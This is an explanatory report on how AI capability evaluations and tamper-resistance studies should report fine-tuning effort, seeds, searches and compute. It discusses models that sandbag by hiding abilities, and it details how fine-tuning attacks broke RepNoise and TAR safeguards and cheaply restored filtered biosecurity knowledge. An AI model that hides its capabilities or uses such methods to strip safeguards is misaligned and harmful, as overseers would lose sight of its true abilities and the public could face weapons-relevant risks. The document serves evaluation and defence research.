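In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training examples, so the report should also state the starting pass rate, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring them.

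If people wrote the training examples, the report should also state how long they had for each one. Redwood Research observes that a person can spend a week producing an action that an AI agent generates in five minutes. Experts who had an hour per example may therefore have demonstrated much less than they could have with a week.

Filtering can limit a test in ways that are easy to miss. Greenblatt and colleagues kept only coding problems that GPT-4 could solve, which was sensible for studying 7-billion-parameter models. Applying the same filter to a stronger model would remove the problems that might show that the model had overtaken GPT-4.

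Training data that shares a benchmark's name may not resemble its test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, whose official training data focuses on reading comprehension while the test covers general knowledge. It also notes that the same base model can perform very differently after fine-tuning on different reasoning datasets.

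Training examples should resemble the test items without copying them. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) makes this distinction and describes an audit of 6,072,160 examples from 309 source tasks. It also cites a rule from the developers of Tulu 3, a language model, who excluded a training dataset if its overlap exceeded 2% of their test suite. If an evaluator applied that limit to a single test of 500 problems, ten leaked problems could remain and add up to 2 points to the score. That would hardly matter for a 35-point gain, but it could change the conclusion when a result is close to a threshold of concern.

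*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a check. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. They listed the text they compared for each test and left out the reference answers. This method works well for copied questions but might miss a training solution that also solves a differently worded test item. In a case like tic-tac-toe, evaluators have to ask whether a model could pass by repeating the demonstrated actions.

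*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that evaluators can't rely on the training run to reveal a leak, because the training loss falls and the test score rises just as they would if the model had really improved. Its remedies include withheld variants of the test and new items written after the training data was collected. A report that mentions an overlap check should also state whether the evaluators tested on any such items.

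### Did the training teach the ability?

A developer might object that fine-tuning on tasks similar to the test teaches the model the ability, so a high score reflects the training data and not the original model. This matters little when evaluators are assessing misuse by someone who can train the model. It matters more when they want to know whether a model was sandbagging, or how much effort an attacker would need.

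Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* how the effort required depends on whether the model already has an ability. People with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one requires more information. But a score before training can't distinguish the two cases, because a hidden ability and a missing one may produce the same score.

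Redwood Research describes a dilemma in choosing training data. If the data closely resembles the test, the model may simply learn the skill. If the data is less similar, the model may keep sandbagging on the test. Tic-tac-toe is an example of the first problem, and Oak is an example of the second.

The training method doesn't settle the question. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that demonstrations can contain behaviour the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make its existing good answers more common. They consider an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of a right answer are:

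$$\frac{q(\text{right})}{q(\text{wrong})} = \frac{p_0(\text{right})}{p_0(\text{wrong})}\,e^{(R_{\text{right}}-R_{\text{wrong}})/\beta}$$

Here *p*₀ is the probability before training, *q* the probability afterwards, *R* the reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and *β* is 0.1. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts before training would then be right about 96% of the time. Training can therefore produce a huge gain while teaching the model very little, because the model could already produce every one of those answers. A model that was right once in a million attempts would reach only about 2%.

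Li and Liu define a model's existing capabilities relative to a budget for sampling, search and training. For example, someone who can run and check 1,000 attempts already has access to an answer that appears once in 1,000. If a report gives the original model's scores for both one attempt and many, readers can see how much of the gain from fine-tuning was already available through repeated sampling.

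A learning curve by data size helps too. If performance jumps after one or two examples and then levels off, the examples probably didn't supply most of the ability. Donoway and colleagues make this idea precise with a quantity called excess description length (EDL):

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - nL_{\text{test}}$$

The term *ℓᵢ* is the model's prediction error on training example *i*, in bits, when it first sees that example. *L*test is the trained model's average error on new examples, and *n* is the number of training examples. EDL estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed.

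Suppose two models each start with an error of 8 bits per answer and finish at 2 bits after 600 examples. One makes the entire improvement after the first example, so its EDL is 6 bits. The other improves steadily over all 600, so its EDL is about 1,800 bits. The second model needed 300 times as much information from the data to make the same improvement.

*Bits That Count*, another ICML 2026 paper, tested this measure on several model families and kinds of task. It reports that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example was sometimes enough to bring it out. Evaluators can calculate EDL from training logs and a test score, so they could publish it without releasing dangerous examples. But EDL depends on the training settings, so comparisons need to use the same settings throughout.

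An early jump in performance can also be misleading. Donoway and colleagues show that a model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the answer format. They recommend scoring only the answer itself. Evaluators could also report how many of the original model's failures were formatting errors.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a control model, one known to lack the ability, on the same data. If it improves as much as the model being evaluated, the data probably taught the skill. The control should be similar in size and general ability, since a much weaker model might fail to learn from examples that would teach a stronger one. One control may not be enough, because the honest models in the auditing game responded quite differently to the same kind of training.

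Evaluators can vary the data as well as the model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training on a few poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score on two of their four tasks. Wrong solutions are unlikely to have taught the model to find right ones, so a similar gain in a real evaluation would suggest that the model already had some of the ability.

Training very few parameters is a newer option. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters leave little room for new knowledge, but the paper presents this only as a possible way to tell revealing a capability from teaching it.

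Transfer to unlike tasks is harder to interpret. A coding demonstration is unlikely to contain the answers to unrelated reasoning questions, so improvement on those questions suggests that training brought out an ability the model already had. But it doesn't show that the model was sandbagging, because the honest reference model in the auditing game gained as much on reasoning from a coding example as from a reasoning example. A lack of transfer also doesn't show that the ability was new, since Oak was hiding its cybersecurity skills and training on other tasks didn't reveal them.

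## Re-tests of tamper-resistant models: seeds, settings and the choice of the reported run

Evaluators fine-tune a locked model to try to recover its hidden capabilities, whereas researchers who build tamper-resistant models hope that fine-tuning will recover nothing. The less ability a fine-tuning attack restores, the better the safeguard looks, so a weak attack makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, just as weak elicitation makes a developer's model look safer than it is.

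In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests behind two published safeguards. They used the models the original researchers released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack those researchers claimed their safeguards could resist. Small changes to the tests defeated both safeguards.

### The original claims

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. They applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their main results covered three learning rates, and they acknowledged that higher rates could break the defence.

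*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method meant mainly to make weapons-relevant knowledge inaccessible. TAR first disrupts that knowledge, then simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The researchers measured success with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores 25%, and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 70% on the biosecurity questions. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on 28 attacks.

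### Four small changes

The RepNoise code did not shuffle the training data and always chose the model's most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first turned shuffling on and ran each attack with five seeds, keeping the same code, data and settings. They could reproduce the published scores with shuffling off, and those scores fell within the range of their shuffled runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an undefended model.

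TAR had the same weakness. For three of its attacks, the original paper reported biosecurity scores after fine-tuning that were close to 25% in two cases and about 45% in the third. With five seeds per attack, the best run exceeded 60% for all three. These gains are far too large to be chance variation in test scores, because the biosecurity section has 1,273 questions and a score of 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The runs had produced different models, and the original paper had reported low-scoring ones.

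Second, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from the company Hugging Face. The attacks became more reliable, and the model with RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended one. Part of the difference may come from an error in the original attack code, which also trained the model on padding (filler that makes examples equally long). The researchers also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When they repeated the test without this overlap, the defence still made no significant difference.

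The third change was to the training settings. One of the published attacks on TAR gave erratic results and sometimes failed, but a different learning-rate schedule made it succeed consistently. Both versions took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than an hour's work for one H100 GPU at typical efficiency. Qi and colleagues found the schedule by asking how the defence worked. The defence seemed to depend on making the first few steps of training unstable, and the published attack's short warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, was not enough to prevent this.

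Finally, the researchers changed the format of the test questions without fine-tuning the model. The first released version of TAR scored around 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When they put the same questions in a chat format and read the answer from the model's full reply, it scored above 45%. A reader who saw only the 25% figure would have concluded that the model had lost knowledge it still had.

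### An average that hid the successful attacks

In their original tests of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, largely broke the safeguard. However, only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the paper's main table gave the average over all 28. Twenty of the attacks used the same dataset and general approach with different settings.

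Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two restore it to 70%. The average is 28%, barely above guessing, although an attacker who tries both kinds can recover all of the lost accuracy. Adding more variants of the failed attacks would bring the average even closer to 25%. Qi and colleagues argue that a security claim should emphasize the worst case rather than the average.

They also tested whether the safeguard had made the model worse at other tasks. A low score on dangerous questions is less impressive if the model has become worse at most things. A later version of TAR scored 4.8% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a smaller loss on general-knowledge questions, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

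### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper and confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the data order. They traced their earlier result to a software fault in which a Hugging Face component replaced the different seeds they had set with a default value. As a result, every data order in their tests had already been used in TAR's training. This is a form of leakage between training and test, and readers could not have detected it from a list of the chosen seeds. Qi and colleagues had noticed the same fault and avoided it by shuffling the data before loading it.

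The developers also found that one of their datasets contained material the model was supposed to forget. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, changing the question format no longer raised the score.

The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Across five data orders, the safeguard held consistently for 500 steps, then became unreliable. The results now cover 26 attacks, with three seeds for each. Average biosecurity accuracy after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61.3% for the best earlier method. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some LoRA-type attacks and attacks with unfamiliar learning rates still work, but argue that the results show progress on tamper resistance is possible.

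That seems a fair reading of the new numbers, and a narrower claim can be useful. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A limit of 500 steps is similar but much less demanding, since an attacker can double the number of steps with a little more GPU time. The main result is also still an average over attacks and seeds, so it understates what the best attack achieves.

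### TamperBench's automated search

These corrections came from outsiders who reran the tests by hand. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) automates much of that work. It cites a review that found papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in independent tests state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred.

TamperBench applies nine attacks to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Some attacks use harmful training data, and others use harmless data to represent a user who weakens a safeguard by accident. One attack alters the model's internal representations of the prompt instead of its weights.

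For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the procedure is as follows:

1. A program called Optuna draws a configuration from a published search space. This gives the possible values for the learning rate, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the number of added parameters.
2. The software fine-tunes the model and scores it twice. StrongREJECT measures from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the model complies with harmful requests, and 560 questions from MMLU-Pro measure general ability.
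3. Optuna uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration, for a total of 40 trials.
4. The researchers discard every trial in which general ability fell by more than 10% from the model's own starting score, and report the most harmful of the rest.

The ability requirement excludes models that comply with everything but are no longer competent enough to help an attacker. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Hossain and colleagues also publish results with a 20% limit and with no limit, so readers can see how much the rule affects the outcome.

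For every model, at least one attack that met the requirement raised harmfulness above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Most defences made little difference. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave the TAR model only 24%.

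The choice of grader also affected the harmfulness scores. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the responses with a second automated grader, TAR averaged 0.41 under malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76. By that measure, TAR looks considerably more protective. After the attacks, it also refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

The researchers also tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened attack, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned defences. With tuned settings, one defence, Booster, cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models.

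### Limits of a 40-trial search

Forty trials per pairing comes to 6,720 trials for the eight attacks that had a search. The total is large, but 40 trials is a fairly thin search of each pairing. The search space for LoRA contains 144 combinations of settings even without the learning rate. Optuna uses earlier results to search more efficiently than random guessing, but it can't guarantee finding the strongest attack.

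The search space also has fixed settings, including the 1,350 examples and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) used in all the main fine-tuning attacks. Hossain and colleagues checked whether such choices matter by running three 70-trial searches on another Llama model. Allowing two other optimizers did not produce stronger attacks. Increasing the harmful dataset from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70, a gain that a search over training settings alone would have missed.

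The paper discloses two exceptions to the 40 trials. The models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had 30 trials per attack and only one or two attacks each. The attack on internal representations had no search, because one run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning. Its comparatively mild effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models is therefore weaker evidence than the other results.

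The paper describes no reruns of the winning configurations with new seeds and no final scoring on prompts not used in the search, so the reported maxima may be slightly too high. If 40 configurations were equally good and each score had random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high on average. An error of that size would not change the finding that every model is vulnerable, but it would matter when comparing CRL, one of the defences (0.87), with no defence (0.88), or when comparing model families with similar scores.

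The ability requirement is also imprecise. A model that starts at 45% can drop by 4.5 points, or about 25 of the 560 questions, and still qualify, so chance may decide borderline trials. The limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked version of TAR qualifies with about 16%, a score that would disqualify any version of the undefended model.

TamperBench's results concern safeguards that make a model refuse. They don't show how well a model resists fine-tuning if its developers kept dangerous material out of its original training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* study.

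### Why a maximum needs a count

Evaluators can reasonably report the best run as a worst-case estimate, since an attacker would also keep the best model. But readers need to know how many runs were done to interpret its score.

If the best run scores high, the share of runs that succeeded indicates how hard the attack is to repeat. Almost anyone who can run the attack a few times could recover an ability that returned in two runs out of five. If it returned in one run out of 500, an attacker may need hundreds of times the compute of the successful run, as well as a way to recognize success.

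If the maximum is low, the count limits what the evaluators can rule out. Suppose an attack works with probability *p* for each new seed. The chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce *n* failures at least 5% of the time is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If every run of an attack fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 95% after one run, 63% after three and 45% after five. A single failed run therefore rules out almost nothing. Even after five failures, the attack could still have a 45% success rate, which would mean it succeeds after slightly more than two attempts on average. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 5%.

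This calculation applies to repeated runs of one configuration. Neither it nor the formula for the expected best of *n* runs applies directly to a search like TamperBench's, where each trial depends on earlier ones. For such a search, as for settings tuned by hand, a list of all trials in order is more informative, because it shows whether the best score was still rising when the search ended.

The number of attempts also matters when comparing defences. A defence that survived five attempts may look stronger than one that failed on the 30th of 40, though the second may be just as good. Researchers who compare defences should give each the same search budget, or show how the maximum score grew with the number of trials.

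### Fields for a worst-case claim

Each field below would have exposed or prevented a problem in one of these studies, or would settle a question that remains open:

| Field | What to record | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Every setting that varied, with its range, and every setting that stayed fixed | Whether a stronger attack may lie outside the search |
| Search method | Manual, grid, random or adaptive | Whether the result supports estimates for smaller searches |
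| Number of trials | Trials for each model and attack, with any exceptions | How hard the evaluators looked, and the likely cost to an attacker |
| Selection rule | The score to maximize, any minimum for general ability and the baseline for that minimum | Whether the chosen model would be useful to an attacker |
| Selection data | The test items and grader used to choose the run, and whether the final score comes from other items | Whether choosing the best run inflated the score |
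| Failed and discarded runs | Their number and scores, and the reason for excluding each | Whether the evaluators threw out successful attacks or counted broken runs as failures |
| Seeds for the final configuration | Number of repeats and every score, with a check that the data order really changed | Whether the result depends on one lucky or unlucky run |
| Software and scoring | Training code and version, prompt format and method of reading answers | Whether a fault or an unusual format could explain a low score |

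The evaluators should set the selection rule before they see the results. Otherwise they could, for example, tighten the ability requirement until it excluded the most harmful run. They should also rerun the chosen configuration with several new seeds and score it on a held-out set to show how reliably an attacker could repeat the result. The original maximum should stay in the record because it shows that the result occurred at least once.

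Failed runs need more explanation than they get in ordinary research papers. A run that crashed or became unstable is not evidence that a safeguard works. TAR's apparent defence was training instability, which a better schedule removed. Recording those runs only as unsuccessful attacks would have hidden the instability, which was the best clue to a stronger attack.

A team could complete these fields without disclosing the successful configuration or the harmful training data, because the range for a setting shows how widely the team searched but not which value worked.

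## Data-filtering studies in biology: how much fine-tuning was tried

RepNoise and TAR tried to protect models that had already learned the dangerous material. Developers can instead remove the material before training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take more data and compute than restoring suppressed knowledge. Three biology studies have tried to measure how much more.

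*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on data filtered to remove documents on biology that could be misused. It reported that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of similar material. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences whose developers had excluded certain viruses from its training data. On one test, fine-tuning restored the excluded knowledge within 50 steps.

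The third study, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and academic partners, is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models of protein sequences with and without viral proteins in the training data. Fine-tuning restored the performance lost to filtering for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

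The studies differ not only in the type of model but also in their units, their definitions of recovery and the attacker's access to data. Their verdicts therefore can't establish that filtering works for language models and fails for biological ones, although that may be true.

### Steps, tokens and compute

A step is one update of the model's weights, and the number of tokens per step varies between studies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens per step, or about 33,000 tokens. Wei and colleagues used 8 sequences of 32,000 tokens, or 256,000 tokens if the 8 sequences are the total across their four GPUs, as their reported hours suggest. Maiwald and colleagues used 262,144 tokens. A step in either of the two biological studies, Wei's and Maiwald's, therefore covered about eight times as many tokens as a step in *Deep Ignorance*.

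Step counts also make *Deep Ignorance* look further ahead of earlier work than it was. Its appendix lists the steps and batch sizes of the largest attacks in ten earlier studies. The longest attack by Qi and colleagues had 1,000 steps, a tenth as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. But Qi and colleagues used batches of up to 64 examples, so their model may have processed 64,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 160,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, or 2.5 times as many.

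Tokens are a better unit, but they aren't equivalent across kinds of model. A token is a word fragment in a language model, a single letter of the genetic code in Evo 2 and one amino acid in a protein model. Larger models also do more calculation per token. A common estimate of the total, which O'Brien and colleagues cite for their original training, is:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For the longest fine-tuning runs, the formula gives about 13 exaFLOPs (13 × 10¹⁸ operations) in *Deep Ignorance*, 22 in BioRiskEval and 24 for the largest protein model. The three studies used similar amounts of compute per run, so compute is unlikely to explain their different conclusions.

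| | Language models | DNA model | Protein models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| Longest fine-tuning run | 10,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Tokens in that run | 305 million | 512 million | 1.3 billion |
| Estimated compute | 13 exaFLOPs | 22 exaFLOPs | 24 exaFLOPs |
| Standard for recovery | Unfiltered twin, no stated threshold | Harmless sequences, or a model of another design | Score of the unfiltered twin |
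| Access to fine-tuning data | On application | Public | Public |

To convert operations into hours, evaluators also need the chip's peak speed *F*, in operations per second, and the share of that speed *u* that the software achieves:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{C}{3600\,F\,u}$$

Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an H100 GPU runs at 34% of its peak throughput and costs $4 per hour. Recovery in their largest model took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or 12 to 20 GPU-hours costing $47 to $79. They published both assumptions, so anyone with cheaper hardware or slower software can redo the calculation.

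In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, but did not make clear whether this meant each run or all four. One run therefore took either 34 GPU-hours or about 8.5 on average. Maiwald and colleagues took the second reading and estimated about $50 for a full run. The token count supports this reading, because doing 13 exaFLOPs in 8.5 GPU-hours requires about 40% of the chip's peak speed, which is normal, whereas 34 GPU-hours would mean about 10%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) kept the attack settings in the main text of the conference version but left out the sentence about hardware.

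### Recovery compared with what?

Maiwald and colleagues call a model recovered when it matches an unfiltered model of the same size on the same test. They could apply this definition because they had trained an unfiltered counterpart for each filtered model, using the same number of steps and tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained an unfiltered twin, but they set no threshold for "resistance", so the two papers describe the same experiment in opposite ways. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues say recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. Both could be fair if the score rose slowly and approached the twin's only at the end. But a developer deciding whether to release a model would draw very different conclusions from them.

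There is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so Wei and colleagues had to use substitutes for a direct comparison. One was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on relatives of a virus they had held out, and within 50 steps its perplexity on the held-out virus fell to the level it had on harmless sequences from its original training. This took 0.72 H100-hours, or about $3 at the price Maiwald and colleagues used. But an unfiltered Evo 2 might have predicted the excluded sequences better or worse than the harmless ones, so this result doesn't show whether fine-tuning fully reversed the effect of filtering.

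On another test, the correlation between Evo 2's predictions of the effects of mutations and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took 28.9 H100-hours. Wei and colleagues compared this with the score of a protein model that had a different design and was trained without such a filter. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded material and improved some of its abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so nobody can tell how much of the loss this fine-tuning recovered.

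Evaluators who have an unfiltered twin of the filtered model must still decide whether to give the twin the same fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth when both were fine-tuned. The 63% figure is more relevant to whether an attacker can regain what the filter removed. Comparing the two fine-tuned models shows whether attackers are still worse off than they would have been without a filter.

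The cost of recovery also depends on the choice of test. In the protein model with 650 million parameters, predictions for one group of excluded proteins recovered after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, and those for another recovered after 4.1 to 4.6. Predictions for two more groups had recovered by the first measurement. The reported cost of $47 to $79 is for the most expensive case, so an attacker interested in one group might pay much less.

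A test can also give a false impression of recovery if a model can pass it without the knowledge it is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions from the answer options alone. They removed these questions from one version of the test. In another version, they hid the list of options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. On that version, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strongly filtered one 24%, about the same as guessing.

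### The cost of data

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle.

For their own attack, O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers collected by WMDP's creators. This gave the attacker an advantage, since the collection included papers used to write the test questions. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help to assemble good data. The $50 of computing time is a small part of that cost. They also note that hazardous data might be harder to compile than this fairly harmless substitute, and that nobody knows how the effort put into a dataset relates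 to its effect on the model.

Most of the relevant data for protein models is already public. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing it out of their estimate, and they consider this omission reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other kinds of model. Their $79 may therefore be close to an attacker's total cost, apart from labour, while the $50 for *Deep Ignorance* is probably far below the total.

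BioRiskEval tests how well fine-tuning works when an attacker has only related data. When Wei and colleagues held out a single species and trained on its close relatives, 50 steps were enough to bring perplexity down to the level for harmless sequences. When they held out a larger and more distant group, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one case, which was still short of that level, and 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement in the other. The model and settings were the same throughout, so a closer match between the training data and the test helped more than 40 times as many training steps.

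The protein models also depended on matching data. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families. They conclude that the models needed data from a family to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalize from other families. In another experiment, they left the family that accounted for most of the loss out of the fine-tuning data, and performance on the remaining families recovered with a similar amount of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data still included those families, so this doesn't show that an attacker could do without matching data.

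### What the studies disclose about settings and searches

The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* describes the original training thoroughly. It lists the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of steps and hardware (128 H100 GPUs). It also reports that one complete training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours and that the compute contract behind all the original training runs was worth $476,000.

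The description of the fine-tuning attack is shorter:

- two passes over the data, with a batch size of 16 and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens
- a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵
- two runs that updated all the parameters and two that used LoRA
- a trial of mixing in ordinary text, which did not strengthen the attack

O'Brien and colleagues say they did their best to make the attacks strong, but they don't list the other learning rates they tried. The omission matters because a different learning-rate schedule was enough to break TAR. O'Brien and colleagues also found, in a side experiment on models trained with false biology documents, that a gradual warm-up made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful.

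Their graphs show the mean and standard deviation across the four attacks, so readers can't tell how well the strongest one did. TAR's average over 28 attacks has the same problem.

Wei and colleagues used a single configuration for all their fine-tuning and published seven of its settings. Searching for better settings would hardly have changed their conclusion about the 50-step recovery, since better settings could only have made it faster, but it could have changed the finding that 2,000 steps had no significant effect, because another learning rate might have worked.

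Maiwald and colleagues trained only one seed per model, because training from scratch is expensive. They acknowledge that this makes differences between model sizes less certain. They also tested only full-parameter fine-tuning and say that cheaper attacks may exist.

The studies differ in what outsiders can check. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering and evaluation code and their models, including the matching model trained on unfiltered data. Other researchers can therefore try stronger attacks on the same models, which is the most useful check on a claim of resistance. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that the filter removed. Wei and colleagues used data and code that were already public.

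Maiwald and colleagues withheld their model weights, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code because their results show how to undo a safeguard cheaply. They do give the settings and filtering rules in an appendix. To repeat the fine-tuning, an outside team would first have to train its own filtered model. By the formulas above, at the same price and efficiency, training one 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000, and training its unfiltered twin would cost the same again.

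### Stating a negative result with its tested range

Maiwald and colleagues scored most of their models every 500 steps of fine-tuning, so they could tell only that a model had recovered between two measurements. They therefore reported the compute needed for recovery as an interval. When a small model had already recovered by the first measurement, they reported an upper limit, such as "below 0.04 exaFLOPs". For a model that hasn't recovered by the end of the run, the appropriate figure is a lower limit, because recovery by this method takes more compute than the amount tested.

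The result for the largest protein model depended on when the evaluators stopped fine-tuning. The model recovered somewhere between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 steps, and the full run was 5,000 steps long. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 3,000 steps, they could have accurately reported that the model had not recovered after nearly 800 million tokens, more than twice as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. They would have missed the recovery by at most 2,000 steps, or about $32 of computing time.

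The claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is therefore incomplete without the range of fine-tuning tested. For *Deep Ignorance*, a fuller statement would give the filtered models' score after four runs of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, at one learning rate, on papers that included sources for the test. It would also include the unfiltered twin's score, the best run as well as the mean, and whether the score was still rising at the end. For the failed test in BioRiskEval, a fuller statement would be that 2,000 steps on related sequences, about 512 million tokens at one learning rate, brought no significant improvement on the held-out group.

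A lower limit applies only to the method tested. Every defence in *Deep Ignorance* failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing a passage with the answer. In BioRiskEval, Wei and colleagues predicted the effects of mutations without fine-tuning. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's internal activations, to 5,600 laboratory measurements. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159, compared with 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on nearly the same test.

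Positive results are also limited to the range tested. The protein study covers one model design with up to 3 billion parameters. The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters to at least 14 exaFLOPs at 3 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues say it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. In their abstract, they call filtering not durable against fine-tuning by someone with modest resources and the relevant data. AISI, in its own summary, more cautiously calls it "not necessarily durable".

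### How to report compute

| Field | What to record | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Steps, tokens per step, distinct examples and passes | Whether two studies trained their models by similar amounts |
| Operations | Total, with the number of parameters and the formula | How runs on different models and chips compare |
| Hardware and time | Type and number of chips, and hours for each run | Whether an attacker could get the equipment |
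| Cost | Price per GPU-hour, its date, and whether data and labour are included | How large a budget an attacker would need |
| Total over all runs | Operations or GPU-hours, including trial, failed and discarded runs | What it cost to find settings that work |
| Point of recovery | The threshold, and an interval or limit for reaching it | Whether the run was long enough |

Several of these fields overlap, so one can reveal a mistake in another. The 17 hours in *Deep Ignorance* were ambiguous by a factor of four, and readers can probably resolve the ambiguity only because the paper also gives the model size and the number of tokens. Operation counts also stay comparable for longer than prices, since the price of a GPU-hour changes from year to year.

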